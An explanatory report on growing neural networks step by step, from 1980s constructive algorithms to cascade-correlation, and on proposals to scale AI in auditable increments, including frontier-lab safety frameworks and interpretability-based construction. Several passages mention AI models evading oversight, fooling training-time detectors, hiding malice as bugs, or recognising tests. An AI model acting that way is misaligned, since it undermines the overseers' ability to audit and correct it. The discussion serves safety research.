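# Growing neural networks step by step: the historical record and what it says about training AI in auditable increments

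## What does it mean to grow a neural network?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, and training is the process that adjusts them. Developers usually choose a network's size before training and keep it fixed. Growing a neural network means starting with a small one and enlarging it during training by adding units, layers or connections. Researchers have done this since the late 1980s, mostly to save computation or to avoid guessing the right size in advance. More recently, some people have proposed scaling AI systems in increments small enough to examine one at a time. Whether growing methods could support this depends on how networks compute, how training changes them and what enlarging them disrupts.

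### A network with two inputs

A neural network is built from units. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and another number called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. A very common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative sum into zero. The network needs a nonlinear function like this because weighted sums of weighted sums are still only weighted sums, no matter how many are stacked.

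Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, give a complete network small enough to check by hand. It computes "exclusive or": the output should be 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. No single unit of the simplest kind can do this, as Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969. Two units placed between the inputs and the output are enough:

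h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂)

For the inputs 1 and 0, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the output y is 1. For the inputs 1 and 1, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so the output is 2 − 2 = 0. Units at the same depth form a layer, and h₁ and h₂ make up this network's hidden layer. The readout is the last layer of weights, which turns the internal features h₁ and h₂ into the output. The network has six weights and three biases (two of which happen to be zero), so its parameter count is nine.

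The textbook supplies the weights, but in practice training has to find them. To do so, it uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Suppose the weight from h₂ to the output were −1 instead of −2. The inputs 1 and 1 would then give an output of 1 where the right answer is 0, and a squared-error loss would be 1. The gradient is how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. For this weight it is 2, so raising the weight would raise the loss, and gradient descent lowers the weight a little instead. A step of 0.1 times the gradient takes it from −1 to −1.2. With the other weights unchanged, this cuts the output to 0.8 and the loss to 0.64. Training repeats such steps over many examples.

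Weights deeper in the network affect the output only through the units above them. For example, the gradient of the weight from x₁ into h₂ is the output's error signal (2) times the weight from h₂ to the output (−1) times the input (1), or −2. Backpropagation computes these products for every weight in one pass from the output back to the input. The right adjustment for one weight therefore depends on the current values of the others. When all the weights train together, each adapts to a changing network.

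### Transformers, parameters and perplexity

Much of the recent evidence on growth comes from large language models. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as one that takes a run of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Current models range from under a billion parameters to many trillions. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion.

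The usual architecture is the transformer, a stack of similar blocks, usually 12 to 96 or more (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Each block contains an attention layer, which gathers information from the current and earlier tokens by a weighted sum, and a feedforward layer, which is a larger version of the two-input network above. In the original transformer, each feedforward layer had 512 inputs, 2,048 hidden units and 512 outputs. That is about 2.1 million parameters per layer, counted the same way as the nine in the network above.

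In each block, the attention layer and then the feedforward layer add their results to the input through residual connections instead of replacing it, so a running sum passes up the whole stack. Designers can therefore insert a new block without immediately changing what the model does, as long as the block adds zero to the sum.

Perplexity is the common measure of language models. Training minimises the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and perplexity is the exponential of that average. A model that spread its probability evenly over ten tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 10. In one of the textbook's examples, a model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for". If "all" does come next, the perplexity on that token is 1/0.44, or about 2.3. A lower perplexity is better, but two models can be compared fairly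 only on the same text split into the same tokens.

### Train, enlarge, train again

Developers usually fix a network's architecture and then train all its weights together, which is called end-to-end training. This method doesn't determine how big the network should be. The course notes *Growing and Pruning Networks* describe a dataset that two hidden units fit as well as forty do, although forty take much longer to train. According to the notes, developers usually guess a size, or try several and keep the best.

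Growth replaces the guess with a loop. In its simplest form, the notes explain, one begins with a single hidden unit and trains until the error stops improving by more than some threshold. One then adds a unit with random weights and resumes training, and stops when an extra unit brings no significant gain. The Growing Wiki's *Introduction*, part of an online reference that a team at the French research institute Inria maintains, writes the general case as two alternating operations. Let Aₜ be the architecture after t enlargements, θₜ its weights and L the loss:

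θ′ₜ = Opt(L, Aₜ, θₜ)

(Aₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁) = T(Aₜ, θ′ₜ)

Opt stands for some number of gradient descent steps on the current architecture. T is the growth operator, which takes the trained network and returns a slightly larger one, including starting values for the new weights. Each use of T is a growth step, and a growth schedule sets when the steps happen, how large they are and how long to train between them.

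The exclusive-or network shows one turn of the loop. It starts with h₁ alone, so y = ReLU(h₁). The output is right for three of the four possible input pairs and wrong for the pair 1 and 1, where it is 2. No choice of weights for a network with this one hidden unit gets all four right. We then add h₂ with the incoming weights given above and an outgoing weight of zero, which leaves the output unchanged at first. The gradient on the new outgoing weight is not zero for the pair 1 and 1, so training pushes the weight down towards −2, where the error disappears. Since h₂ is zero for the other three pairs, their outputs never change. This makes the addition easy to audit, but it depends on incoming weights that someone picked by hand. In a network of realistic size, a new unit will normally respond to many inputs, including some that the old network already handled well.

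The Growing Wiki lists two common motives for growing a network: to use less compute than training at full size throughout, and to end with a model "just large enough" for its task. It does not list inspection, and researchers have mostly judged growing methods by accuracy, size and compute. On these measures, growing can come close to ordinary training but doesn't always match it. *ROOTS* (2026), a growing method, produces a series of networks of increasing size in one run, in about the time of a standard training run or less, but a grown network is still slightly less accurate than the same architecture trained from scratch.

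### What a growth step adds

The Growing Wiki sorts growth by direction. A network grows in width when its existing layers gain units or connections, and in depth when it gains whole layers or blocks. The nine-parameter network makes the difference concrete:

| Change | Parameters afterwards |
|---|---|
| One more hidden unit | 13 |
| A new layer of two units before the output | 15 |
| A direct connection from x₁ to the output | 10 |
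| More training at the same size | 9 |

The last row is not growth, although it is also called "scaling". Jurafsky and Martin list three main influences on a language model's performance: the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computation spent on training. A developer can increase the last two without changing the architecture. This may change the model's behaviour a great deal, but it adds no new part to the network, and any weight may have changed. A proposal to scale in small steps therefore has to specify which quantity the steps increase.

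### Where, when and how

Any growth operator involves choices that the two formulas leave open. *When, where, and how to add new neurons to ANNs* (Maile, Rachelson and colleagues, 2022) separates the question of when to add units from where to put them, how many to add and how to set their first weights. In this framework, a test on each layer after every step of gradient descent determines how many units to add, often zero. One version of the test measures how much the activations of a layer's units differ from one another. If they are still about as distinct as at the start of training, the layer may be too small, so it grows. Growth pauses if many of them have become redundant.

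Other methods use different signals to decide where to grow the network. *ROOTS* estimates how much each block's existing channels (the counterpart of units in image networks) contribute, using gradients that ordinary training already computes. It then places new channels based on these estimates, within a computing budget. To decide where to add layers, *An optimal control approach for neural network architecture adaptation* (2026) derives an upper bound on the error caused by having too few layers. The bound has one term for each gap between neighbouring layers, and the method adds a new layer where the term is largest.

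There is less agreement on when to grow. *Growing Networks with Autonomous Pruning* (2026) waits until the network has settled, on the reasoning that units should be added only when the current architecture can improve no further. Maile and colleagues object that waiting pushes growth late into training, and hold that a grown network must also grow before it has settled if it is to compete on training cost. Many methods instead grow on a schedule fixed in advance, as the survey table in The Growing Wiki's *When to grow?* shows. The choice matters to anyone who wants to inspect the network between growth steps, because a settled network is stable, while one that grows mid-training is changing through both learning and growth.

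How to add units has received by far the most attention. Random outgoing weights are risky because they feed noise into units that already work. *ROOTS* gives new channels random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, as in the exclusive-or example. *FlowGenesis* (Kazanskii, 2026) instead splits an existing unit. The new unit copies the old one's incoming weights with a little noise, and each gets half of the old outgoing weight, so their combined contribution stays nearly the same. Both methods are function-preserving growth, or close to it, meaning that the enlarged network gives the same output as before at the moment of growth. This is guaranteed only until the next training step.

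### Frozen or retrained

After a growth step, training may keep changing the old weights or leave them fixed. A component is frozen when training no longer changes its weights. *Self-Expanding Neural Networks* (2023) notes both approaches among earlier growing methods.

*Plasticity of Growing and Elastic Neural Networks in Online Continual Learning* (Kong and Sutton, 2026) compares two networks that differ only in whether older units' incoming weights are frozen. Each network gains one hidden unit at a time, and every new unit receives the original inputs and the outputs of all earlier hidden units. In the "staged" network, a unit's incoming weights freeze when the next unit arrives, while the readout stays trainable. In the "adaptive" network, all weights stay trainable. On a long series of digit-recognition tasks, each with its pixels scrambled differently, the staged network's accuracy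 declined and the adaptive network's stayed high. The test puts freezing at a disadvantage, because features fitted to one scrambling are of little use for another. It also scored each network only on the current task, so it measured the ability to keep learning but not how much the network retained from earlier tasks.

Freezing is now also routine when developers fit a large model to a new purpose. They train an adapter, a small addition to the frozen network, which takes relatively little computation. In the common kind, LoRA, the original weight matrix W stays fixed and training adjusts two thin matrices whose product is added to it. If W is 512 by 512, it has 262,144 entries, while two matrices with an inner dimension of 8 have 8,192 in total. The model's behaviour changes even though the original weights don't, because the adapter alters each layer's output and therefore the inputs to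 later layers.

### An outline of the periods

The first methods for growing neural networks were constructive algorithms, which start with a small network and add units or layers until the error is low enough. Timur Ash published Dynamic Node Creation in 1989. In 1990, Scott Fahlman and Christian Lebiere published cascade-correlation, which adds hidden units one at a time and freezes their incoming weights.

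In the 1990s and 2000s, other researchers turned to topology evolution, which uses mutation and selection across a population of networks to change their units and connections. Its best-known method, NEAT, dates from 2002.

Starting in 2006, Geoffrey Hinton and others trained deep networks one layer at a time, with each new layer on top of those already trained, and then usually adjusted all the layers together. They did this to make deep networks trainable at all, and they normally chose the final size beforehand.

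The current period began around 2016, when Net2Net and Network Morphism showed how to widen or deepen a trained network without changing its output. Researchers later applied the idea to transformers, where discarding a smaller trained model wastes an expensive training run.

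## Who proposes to scale AI in auditable increments, and what would have to be true?

Many of the people who want to scale AI in auditable increments, each small enough to check before the next begins, work on AI safety. Their proposals are of two kinds, which are easy to confuse. In staged testing, developers raise a model's capability, or the computing power that goes into it, by a limited amount and test the result before going further. In construction from inspected parts, people examine pieces of the network itself and build the system from those they understand.

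The two families produce different kinds of auditable increment. Staged testing does not require a different training method, so developers can use end-to-end training throughout. Any weight may then change between two tests, and the tests mainly measure behaviour. Construction from inspected parts requires each increment to be a part of the network itself, with boundaries that an inspector can find.

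### Raising capability in steps

In April 2023, Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued for a form of staged testing. He said AI needs "early and frequent contact with reality" so that developers notice their prediction errors (quoted in Willison, 2023). One way to provide this is to release successive checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during a single training run. Users would then get "a continuum of incrementally-better AIs" instead of occasional large upgrades. The steps can be very small because saving another checkpoint is inexpensive, but testing each one well takes money and time.

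Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from the company's models. An earlier version required a comprehensive assessment whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold, or after a set period of improvements to an already trained model. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computation, so tripling both computation and algorithmic efficiency increases it ninefold. If a ninefold increase took a year, a fourfold increase would take seven to eight months. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the set period from three months to six because the shorter interval had pushed teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

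The same revision dropped a fixed sixfold buffer between current models and a danger threshold. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. Anthropic (2026) adds in its version history that its evaluators had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and had relied on rough predictions instead. The company saw little danger in this while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but thought it might need quantitative predictions later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as one limitation, that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

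According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, until February 2026 the tests came with a commitment from the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next risk level. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ended this unilateral commitment. Anthropic argues that overall risk depends on every developer, so if one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

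Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2. Under it, Anthropic commits to delay a "highly capable" model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also commits to a delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can show they have contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic does not yet match them. It can also pause in other circumstances.

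### The thresholds now in force

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all define thresholds by what a model can do, not by its size. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open new ones. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. It adds lower "tracked" levels for some risks, including one for models that can understand their own situation and evade basic oversight.

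| Framework | Capabilities with thresholds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons (two levels); sabotage by misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; automated research | Public risk analysis; a commitment to delay only in the two situations above |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | At High, security controls, plus misuse safeguards for external releases with biological, chemical or cyber capability |
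| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; faster or automated AI research | Security measures and safeguards, with a safety case before external release |

These descriptions are hard to turn into measurements. Anthropic considers its research threshold crossed if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. The company revised this definition in April and again in July 2026, and says it "has proven difficult to operationalize". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum analysis of the 2025 version, finds that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capability.

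Google DeepMind comes close to testing along Brockman's continuum. After a round of post-training, which refines a model after its main training run, the company checks whether capabilities have grown materially since the last checkpoint that had a full assessment. It repeats the full assessment before an external release only if capabilities have grown materially and the growth could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It also sets "alert thresholds" to warn it when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the current version of the framework, welcomes the tracked levels but objects that the company still relies on its own judgment, with limited external accountability.

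OpenAI put staged testing into practice in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Meanwhile, it trained and evaluated models at smaller scale to see how they behaved and whether its safeguards worked. It estimated that its expanded monitoring added roughly 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework.

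### Setting a speed limit

Thresholds determine what happens at certain points, but they do not limit how quickly a developer moves between them. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower growth in capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Two months later, he proposed that legislation include a speed limit on AI improving AI, along with mandatory risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside the companies (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Parekh (2026, *AI*) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

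Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers Amodei's plan a step in the right direction but far too short. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so countries would probably have to slow down together. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international agreement, whereas Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. They differ partly on how much a short wait can achieve. Ninety days are useful if auditors already know what to look for and just need time, but if the methods don't exist yet, the wait would have to be long enough to invent them.

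### Building from inspected parts

The second family of proposals responds to the complaint that trained networks are opaque, even to the people who trained them. Interpretability research tries to work out what these networks compute internally, and the proposals differ in how they would use the results.

One scheme rebuilds a model from an interpretation of it. Developers train an ordinary network, which they do not trust. Interpretability tools then produce a description of what each component does, and people correct the description, for example by removing components that reason about human supervisors. For each component in the corrected description, developers train a small network to imitate a human doing that component's job. In an image model, one small network might learn to find edges from human labels. Another might find cars from the positions of windows, wheels and car bodies.

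The scheme is attractive because a mistake in the interpretation should make the new model perform badly rather than leave it with a hidden danger. But its proposers concede that people would have to understand nearly everything the original model does, which may be more than ordinary auditing requires. They also see a problem with choosing the size of the parts. Knowing that a tiny part combines two signals doesn't explain what the whole model is doing. Larger parts are easier to reason about, but people may be unable to describe them accurately enough to preserve performance. One reply adds that some parts may be irreducibly complex.

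Because running thousands of small models is expensive, the scheme's last step would be to distil the assembly into a single network by training it to reproduce the assembly's outputs. Developers could still run the assembly to check particular cases, but the network in use would have new weights, all trained together, and nobody would have inspected its parts.

Constructability, or "safety via pull request", replaces most of the training with programming. A language model writes the AI system as readable code and submits each new feature or correction as a pull request, a proposed change that reviewers can reject before it enters the program. Tests and simulations also check the code. Supporters cite the chess program Stockfish, which used no deep learning before 2020. By then, its developers had raised its rating by more than 700 points while the code stayed about the same length.

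The supporters' own prototype combined explicit structure with small neural networks to recognise one class of flower in photographs. One network learned to detect petals, another learned to detect the central disc, and a third built on them to detect flower heads with 85% accuracy. The full recogniser reached 76% on a balanced set of images with and without the flower, against 92% for a conventional network with 1,000 parameters. Guessing would score 50%, and the prototype made three times as many errors as the conventional network. A result on one class of flower is little evidence about systems that handle language, and a reader asked for a demonstration with text.

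Another reader questioned whether readable code is safe code. Skilled programmers can disguise malicious behaviour as an innocent mistake, so reviewers may have to rule out every bug to rule out malice. The proposers' working hypothesis is that they can neglect deep deception by the AI that writes the code. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether plain code can match a large neural network at tasks such as processing language or playing Go.

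### Small modules and guided training

*Neural net / decision tree hybrids* proposes keeping neural networks but splitting them into modules small enough for an expert to understand. Its estimate of the right module size is based on an earlier project, in which researchers understood about 50,000 parameters of an image network well enough to reimplement them by hand, and assumes that progress will raise this to 500,000. A hypothetical model with 300 trillion parameters would then consist of 600 million modules, far too many to inspect. The hope is to compress the model about a thousandfold, to half a million modules. Even then, one person inspecting a module every working day would need about 2,000 years, not counting the connections between modules, so most of the auditing would have to be automated.

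Under the plan, the network grows by adding branches of modules, each of which handles part of the data. When a branch's performance keeps falling over several batches, training restores the branch to its best earlier state and starts a new one for the data that caused the decline. Inspectors could also remove a bad branch and retrain only that part. To test whether they understand a module, they would write a replacement by hand and see whether the network, after more training, performs about as well as before.

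The post accepts that all this may reduce performance, and calls the loss an "interpretability tax". It suggests that even a company focused on short-term profit might accept a small loss in return for lower risk. It also warns against splitting too finely, because more pieces are harder to keep track of and tight restrictions may weaken the model. Recent transformers that add new blocks on top of frozen ones use a similar idea with much larger parts.

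The interpretability company Goodfire wants to inspect what each training example would teach a model and then decide how much of it the model learns, an approach it calls intentional design. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* compares ordinary training to steering by a rear-view mirror, because developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the set-up and try again.

Goodfire gives the example of a text that solves simple maths problems in the voice of a pirate. Training a model on many such texts would improve its maths but also make it always talk like a pirate. Interpretability tools can split the gradient from the text into directions that correspond to recognisable features, so a developer could in principle keep the maths without the pirate talk. Deleting the pirate direction from the gradient doesn't work, because the model still learns the habit in another way.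 Goodfire reports that other algorithms can separate the two, although so far its techniques shape only relatively simple behaviours.

The company also answers two objections. The first is that a model trained against a detector for bad behaviour will learn to fool the detector. In Goodfire's work on reducing false statements, the detector ran on a frozen copy of the model and supplied the reward for training the original. The detector could still identify false statements in the trained model, and the method kept working over billions of tokens of training. The second objection is that interpretability tools used in training can no longer serve as an independent test. Goodfire suggests keeping separate tools for testing, but concedes that this remedy is hypothetical and that tools built on the same assumptions may miss the same problems.

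Goodfire identifies another problem, which it has not solved. During training, the meaning of a model's components drifts and different parts adapt to one another, so an interpretation can become outdated. Developmental interpretability, which studies how a network's internal structure forms, and methods for comparing checkpoints are relevant to this problem.

### Four conditions

The proposals depend on some of the same conditions, although none provides a list. The four conditions below are this report's own way of organizing the question.

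Changes must be separable, so that an inspector can tell what each step altered. The effect of adding h₂ to the exclusive-or network was easy to see because h₂ stayed at zero for three of the four input pairs. A pull request shows exactly which lines of code differ, though not every consequence of the difference. Intentional design has a harder requirement, which is that a developer can accept one change and decline another. The developer cannot do this if the maths and the pirate talk depend on the same internal features.

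Earlier audits must stay valid after each step, or inspectors have to re-examine everything. Google DeepMind relies on earlier audits staying valid when it skips a full assessment because capabilities have not grown materially. The modular plan relies on the same thing whenever a new branch joins branches that inspectors have already approved. Freezing the old weights does not guarantee it, because added weights can still change how the model behaves, as LoRA adapters do.

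Steps must also have predictable effects. If a small step unexpectedly produces a large change, the audit comes too late to prevent whatever happened during the step. Anthropic's abandoned buffer and Google DeepMind's alert thresholds both depend on a forecast of how much a model could change between tests. OpenAI's smaller training runs helped predict the large one only to the extent that behaviour at one scale indicates behaviour at the next.

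Finally, the loss of quality must be acceptable. In constructed systems, the loss is in accuracy, as in the flower prototype. Staged testing need not make the model worse, but it takes time and computation, and a developer may have a weaker model than its competitors while it waits. Anthropic gave this kind of competition as its reason for ending the unilateral pause commitment.

The proposals lean on the conditions to different degrees:

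| Proposal | Separable changes | Valid earlier audits | Predictable effects | Affordable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged testing | Little | Partly, when developers skip full tests | Heavily | Heavily, in time and computation |
| Rebuilding from an interpretation | Heavily | Heavily, through distillation | Little | Heavily |
| Constructability | Heavily | Partly, since tests can run again after each change | Partly, through simulation | Heavily |
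| Small audited modules | Heavily | Heavily | Partly, since bad branches can go back to an earlier state | Heavily |
| Intentional design | Heavily | Heavily, for the interpretation that guides training | Heavily, for each example | Little, if it makes training more efficient as Goodfire expects |

Even if all four conditions hold, how much an audit reveals about an increment depends on how good the audit is. In its risk report, Anthropic concedes that its models might have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

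## How did the first constructive algorithms build networks unit by unit?

The first constructive algorithms mostly added one unit at a time, and several froze each unit before adding the next. In principle, this is close to what building a network from inspected parts requires, but the inventors wanted to avoid guessing how large a network should be, to prove that training would succeed, or to make it faster.

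### Towers, pyramids and flat error curves

Alexey Ivakhnenko, working in Kyiv, introduced an early forerunner, the group method of data handling, in 1968. It fits a polynomial with six coefficients to each pair of inputs. It keeps the polynomials that predict best on data held back from the fitting, and their outputs become the inputs to the next layer. It adds layers until the error on the held-back data stops falling, and each layer is frozen before the next one begins.

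*Three Constructive Algorithms For Network Learning* (Gallant, 1986) uses threshold units, which are on if the weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a threshold and off otherwise. The classic training method for such a unit is the perceptron rule, which changes the weights after every mistake. It finds weights that make no mistakes if any exist, but otherwise never stops changing them. Gallant's "pocket algorithm" runs the same rule and also stores the best weights found so far.

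Gallant's tower construction stacks these units. The first unit receives the inputs, and its weights freeze after training. Each later unit receives the inputs and the output of the unit just below it, and the top unit supplies the answer. For exclusive-or, two units are enough (an "on" unit counts as 1 and an "off" unit as 0):

A is on if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5

B is on if 2A − x₁ − x₂ > 0.5

A is wrong only when both inputs are 1, and B is right in all four cases.

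*Small Nets and Short Paths* (Frean, 1990) gives a geometrical reason why a new unit can always improve on the one below it. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, the possible input patterns are the corners of a cube, or of its counterpart in more dimensions, and a flat cut can separate any corner from all the others. Suppose the existing unit, A, is wrongly off for one pattern. The new unit, B, can copy A through a large weight and use its own input weights to come on for that corner as well. B is then correct on every pattern that A got right, plus that one.

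Gallant tried the tower on parity, where the answer depends on whether an odd number of inputs are on. He expected to need three levels for three inputs, but the algorithm built only two. This led him to the general result that a tower needs only (n + 1)/2 levels for n inputs when n is odd. He also proposed an "inverted pyramid", in which each new unit receives the outputs of all earlier units. He expected it to need fewer levels, but it might learn more slowly because each unit has more weights to set. Frean later tested towers on random functions of six inputs and found no strong benefit from connecting new units to more of their predecessors.

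Gallant argued that finding a network and its weights together is easier than finding the weights alone, because a fixed network constrains the solution and removing that constraint gives the algorithm more freedom. Theory also supported the objection to fixed networks. Frean cites proofs that deciding whether a given network can perform a given task is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for the general case.

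Timur Ash's dynamic node creation kept backpropagation and simply enlarged the hidden layer. Ash (1989), in *Dynamic node creation in backpropagation networks*, added units one at a time until the output was accurate enough. On small tasks such as parity and binary addition, the procedure often found the smallest network known to work. The signal to grow is a flat error curve. As Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, describe it, a new unit arrives when

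(E(t − δ) − E(t)) / E(t₀) < Δ

Here E(t) is the error at time t, t₀ is the time of the last addition, δ is the interval over which the algorithm measures the slope, and Δ is the trigger value. The algorithm also waits at least δ after each addition to give the network time to use the new unit.

New units start with small random weights, so the error usually jumps before it falls again. Reed and Marks point out that setting all the new weights to zero would avoid the jump, but backpropagation would then leave them near zero, the error would stay flat, and the algorithm would keep adding useless units. (In the exclusive-or example at the start of this report, only the outgoing weight of h₂ was zero, so training could still change it.) Unlike the tower, dynamic node creation leaves every weight trainable and has no proof that adding units will eventually bring the error to zero.

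### Why the errors must fall

Frean's upstart algorithm adds units to correct the mistakes of existing ones. It first trains the output unit, Z, directly on the task and then freezes it. If Z is on for any patterns when it should be off, the algorithm adds a unit X and trains it to be on for exactly those patterns. A large negative weight from X to Z then switches Z off. A second unit, Y, corrects the opposite mistake in the same way, through a large positive weight.

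Parity with three inputs shows how this works. A single threshold unit must make at least two mistakes on this task. One that makes exactly two is

Z is on if x₁ + x₂ − x₃ > 0.5

It is wrongly on for the pattern 1, 1, 0 and wrongly off for 0, 0, 1. The two correctors each need to pick out one corner of the cube:

X is on if x₁ + x₂ − x₃ > 1.5

Y is on if x₃ − x₁ − x₂ > 0.5

With X and Y added, Z is on if x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 3X + 3Y > 0.5, which gives the right output for all eight patterns. The correction has to outweigh anything the inputs contribute, and 3 is enough here because x₁ + x₂ − x₃ stays between −1 and 2.

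On harder tasks, X and Y will make mistakes of their own, but the total still has to fall. Suppose Z is wrongly on for p patterns and wrongly off for q. If X were always off, it would be wrong on all p patterns. By the corner argument, some set of weights turns X on for one of them and nothing else, so with the best weights X makes at most p − 1 mistakes. Each of those leaves at most one mistake in Z, so with X's correction Z makes at most p − 1 + q mistakes, at least one fewer than before. If X still makes mistakes, it gets two correctors of its own, and so on down a branching tree. The number of mistakes is a whole number that shrinks at every branch, so eventually the lowest units make none. The units they correct are then right too, and so on up to Z.

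This is a rare case of a growth step whose effect people can predict, but they can predict only the number of mistakes on the training patterns, not which answers will change. X may switch Z off for some patterns that Z had right, as long as it corrects more mistakes than it adds. The proof also doesn't cover patterns outside the training set, where X still overrides Z whenever X is on.

The proof has two other limits. It shows that useful weights exist, but Frean knew of no bound on how long the pocket algorithm might take to find them. It also assumes that any single pattern can be separated from the rest. This is always possible for binary inputs but not for real-valued ones, where one pattern can lie in the middle of others. In one experiment, Frean avoided this problem by placing all the patterns on the surface of a sphere.

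Mézard and Nadal (1989), in *Learning in feedforward layered networks*, obtained a similar guarantee by building complete layers. In their tiling algorithm, each layer starts with a "master" unit, which is trained to give the right answer. If it fails, the algorithm adds "ancillary" units until the layer is faithful, meaning that no two patterns with different correct answers produce the same outputs from the layer. In exclusive-or, the first master might be on whenever at least one input is 1. It then gives the same output for 1, 1 as for 1, 0 and 0, 1, although the correct answers differ. One ancillary unit, trained on those three patterns alone, can separate 1, 1 from the other two. The next layer's master can then use the outputs of both units to give the right answer for all four patterns.

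Each master can make at least one fewer mistake than the last. A new master could copy the previous one, with the same number of errors. Small extra weights from the other units, chosen to match one misclassified pattern, can then correct that pattern. These weights would push a correctly classified pattern equally hard toward the wrong answer only if the two patterns had identical representations in the layer and opposite answers. Faithfulness rules that out, so the weights can always be large enough to correct the chosen pattern but small enough to keep the others correct.

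Mézard and Nadal's program solved parity for up to nine inputs with a single hidden layer that had as many units as inputs, and used 11 units for ten inputs. For six inputs, the result was equivalent to what a person might design, with each hidden unit responding when at least a certain number of inputs were on. A second task was to decide whether a row of 25 inputs contained at least two separate clumps of "on" inputs. The program fitted every training set for this task perfectly, but did not find the simple human solution. In the hardest version, with 600 training patterns, it used 8.5 layers on average.

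Frean compared the two methods and found that upstart built about half as many units as tiling on random functions and about a fifth as many on the clumps task. The comparison favours upstart because Frean trained its units with a new rule, the "thermal perceptron", and the tiling units with the older pocket algorithm. Frean acknowledges that the new rule may have been crucial. An algorithm that guarantees zero errors can also reach them largely by memorising, as upstart did on the random functions, which have no structure to discover and required about one unit for every nine training patterns.

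### Moving targets and herds

Cascade-correlation, the best known of the early constructive algorithms, was a response to the slowness of backpropagation, which often took thousands of epochs (passes through the training data) even on small problems. Fahlman and Lebiere (1991) attribute this slowness to two problems in *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture*, the revised version of a February 1990 report. One is the difficulty of choosing how far to move the weights at each step. Fahlman had already developed quickprop, a faster form of backpropagation, to address this. It uses the last two slopes of the error for each weight to estimate where the minimum lies.

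Fahlman and Lebiere call the other problem the moving target problem. A hidden unit receives only its inputs and an error signal from the output, and training adjusts it to reduce that error. But all the other units are changing at the same time, so the error keeps changing too. They call the result "a complex dance", and the units can take a long time to settle into stable roles.

They illustrate it with the herd effect. Suppose the hidden units need to handle two subtasks, A and B, and any unit could do either. If A causes more of the error, training pushes all the units towards A. Once they have solved A redundantly, only B still causes error, so they all start moving towards B and lose their solution to A. The units usually divide between the subtasks eventually, but this can take a long time. Random starting weights help at first by making the units different, but the differences tend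 to fade during training. In *Deep Learning*, a later set of slides, Fahlman compares the process to musical chairs.

Fahlman and Lebiere note that backpropagation slows down sharply as a network gains hidden layers. They attribute part of the slowdown to the error signal weakening as it passes down through the layers. They believe the moving target problem accounts for another part, though they did not measure this effect directly. Their remedy is to keep nearly all of the network fixed and train only one hidden unit at a time.

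### How cascade-correlation adds a unit

The network starts without hidden units. Every input, including a constant bias input of 1, connects directly to every output. Training adjusts the weights on these connections, which make up the readout, until the error has not improved significantly for a user-chosen number of epochs, called the patience. The algorithm then measures the error over the whole training set and stops if it is low enough. Otherwise, it adds a hidden unit.

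The new unit begins as a candidate. It receives all the inputs and the outputs of all the existing hidden units, as in Gallant's inverted pyramid, but its own output goes nowhere yet. Training adjusts its incoming weights to make its output rise and fall with the error that remains. The score to maximise is

S = Σₒ | Σₚ (Vₚ − V̄)(Eₚₒ − Ēₒ) |

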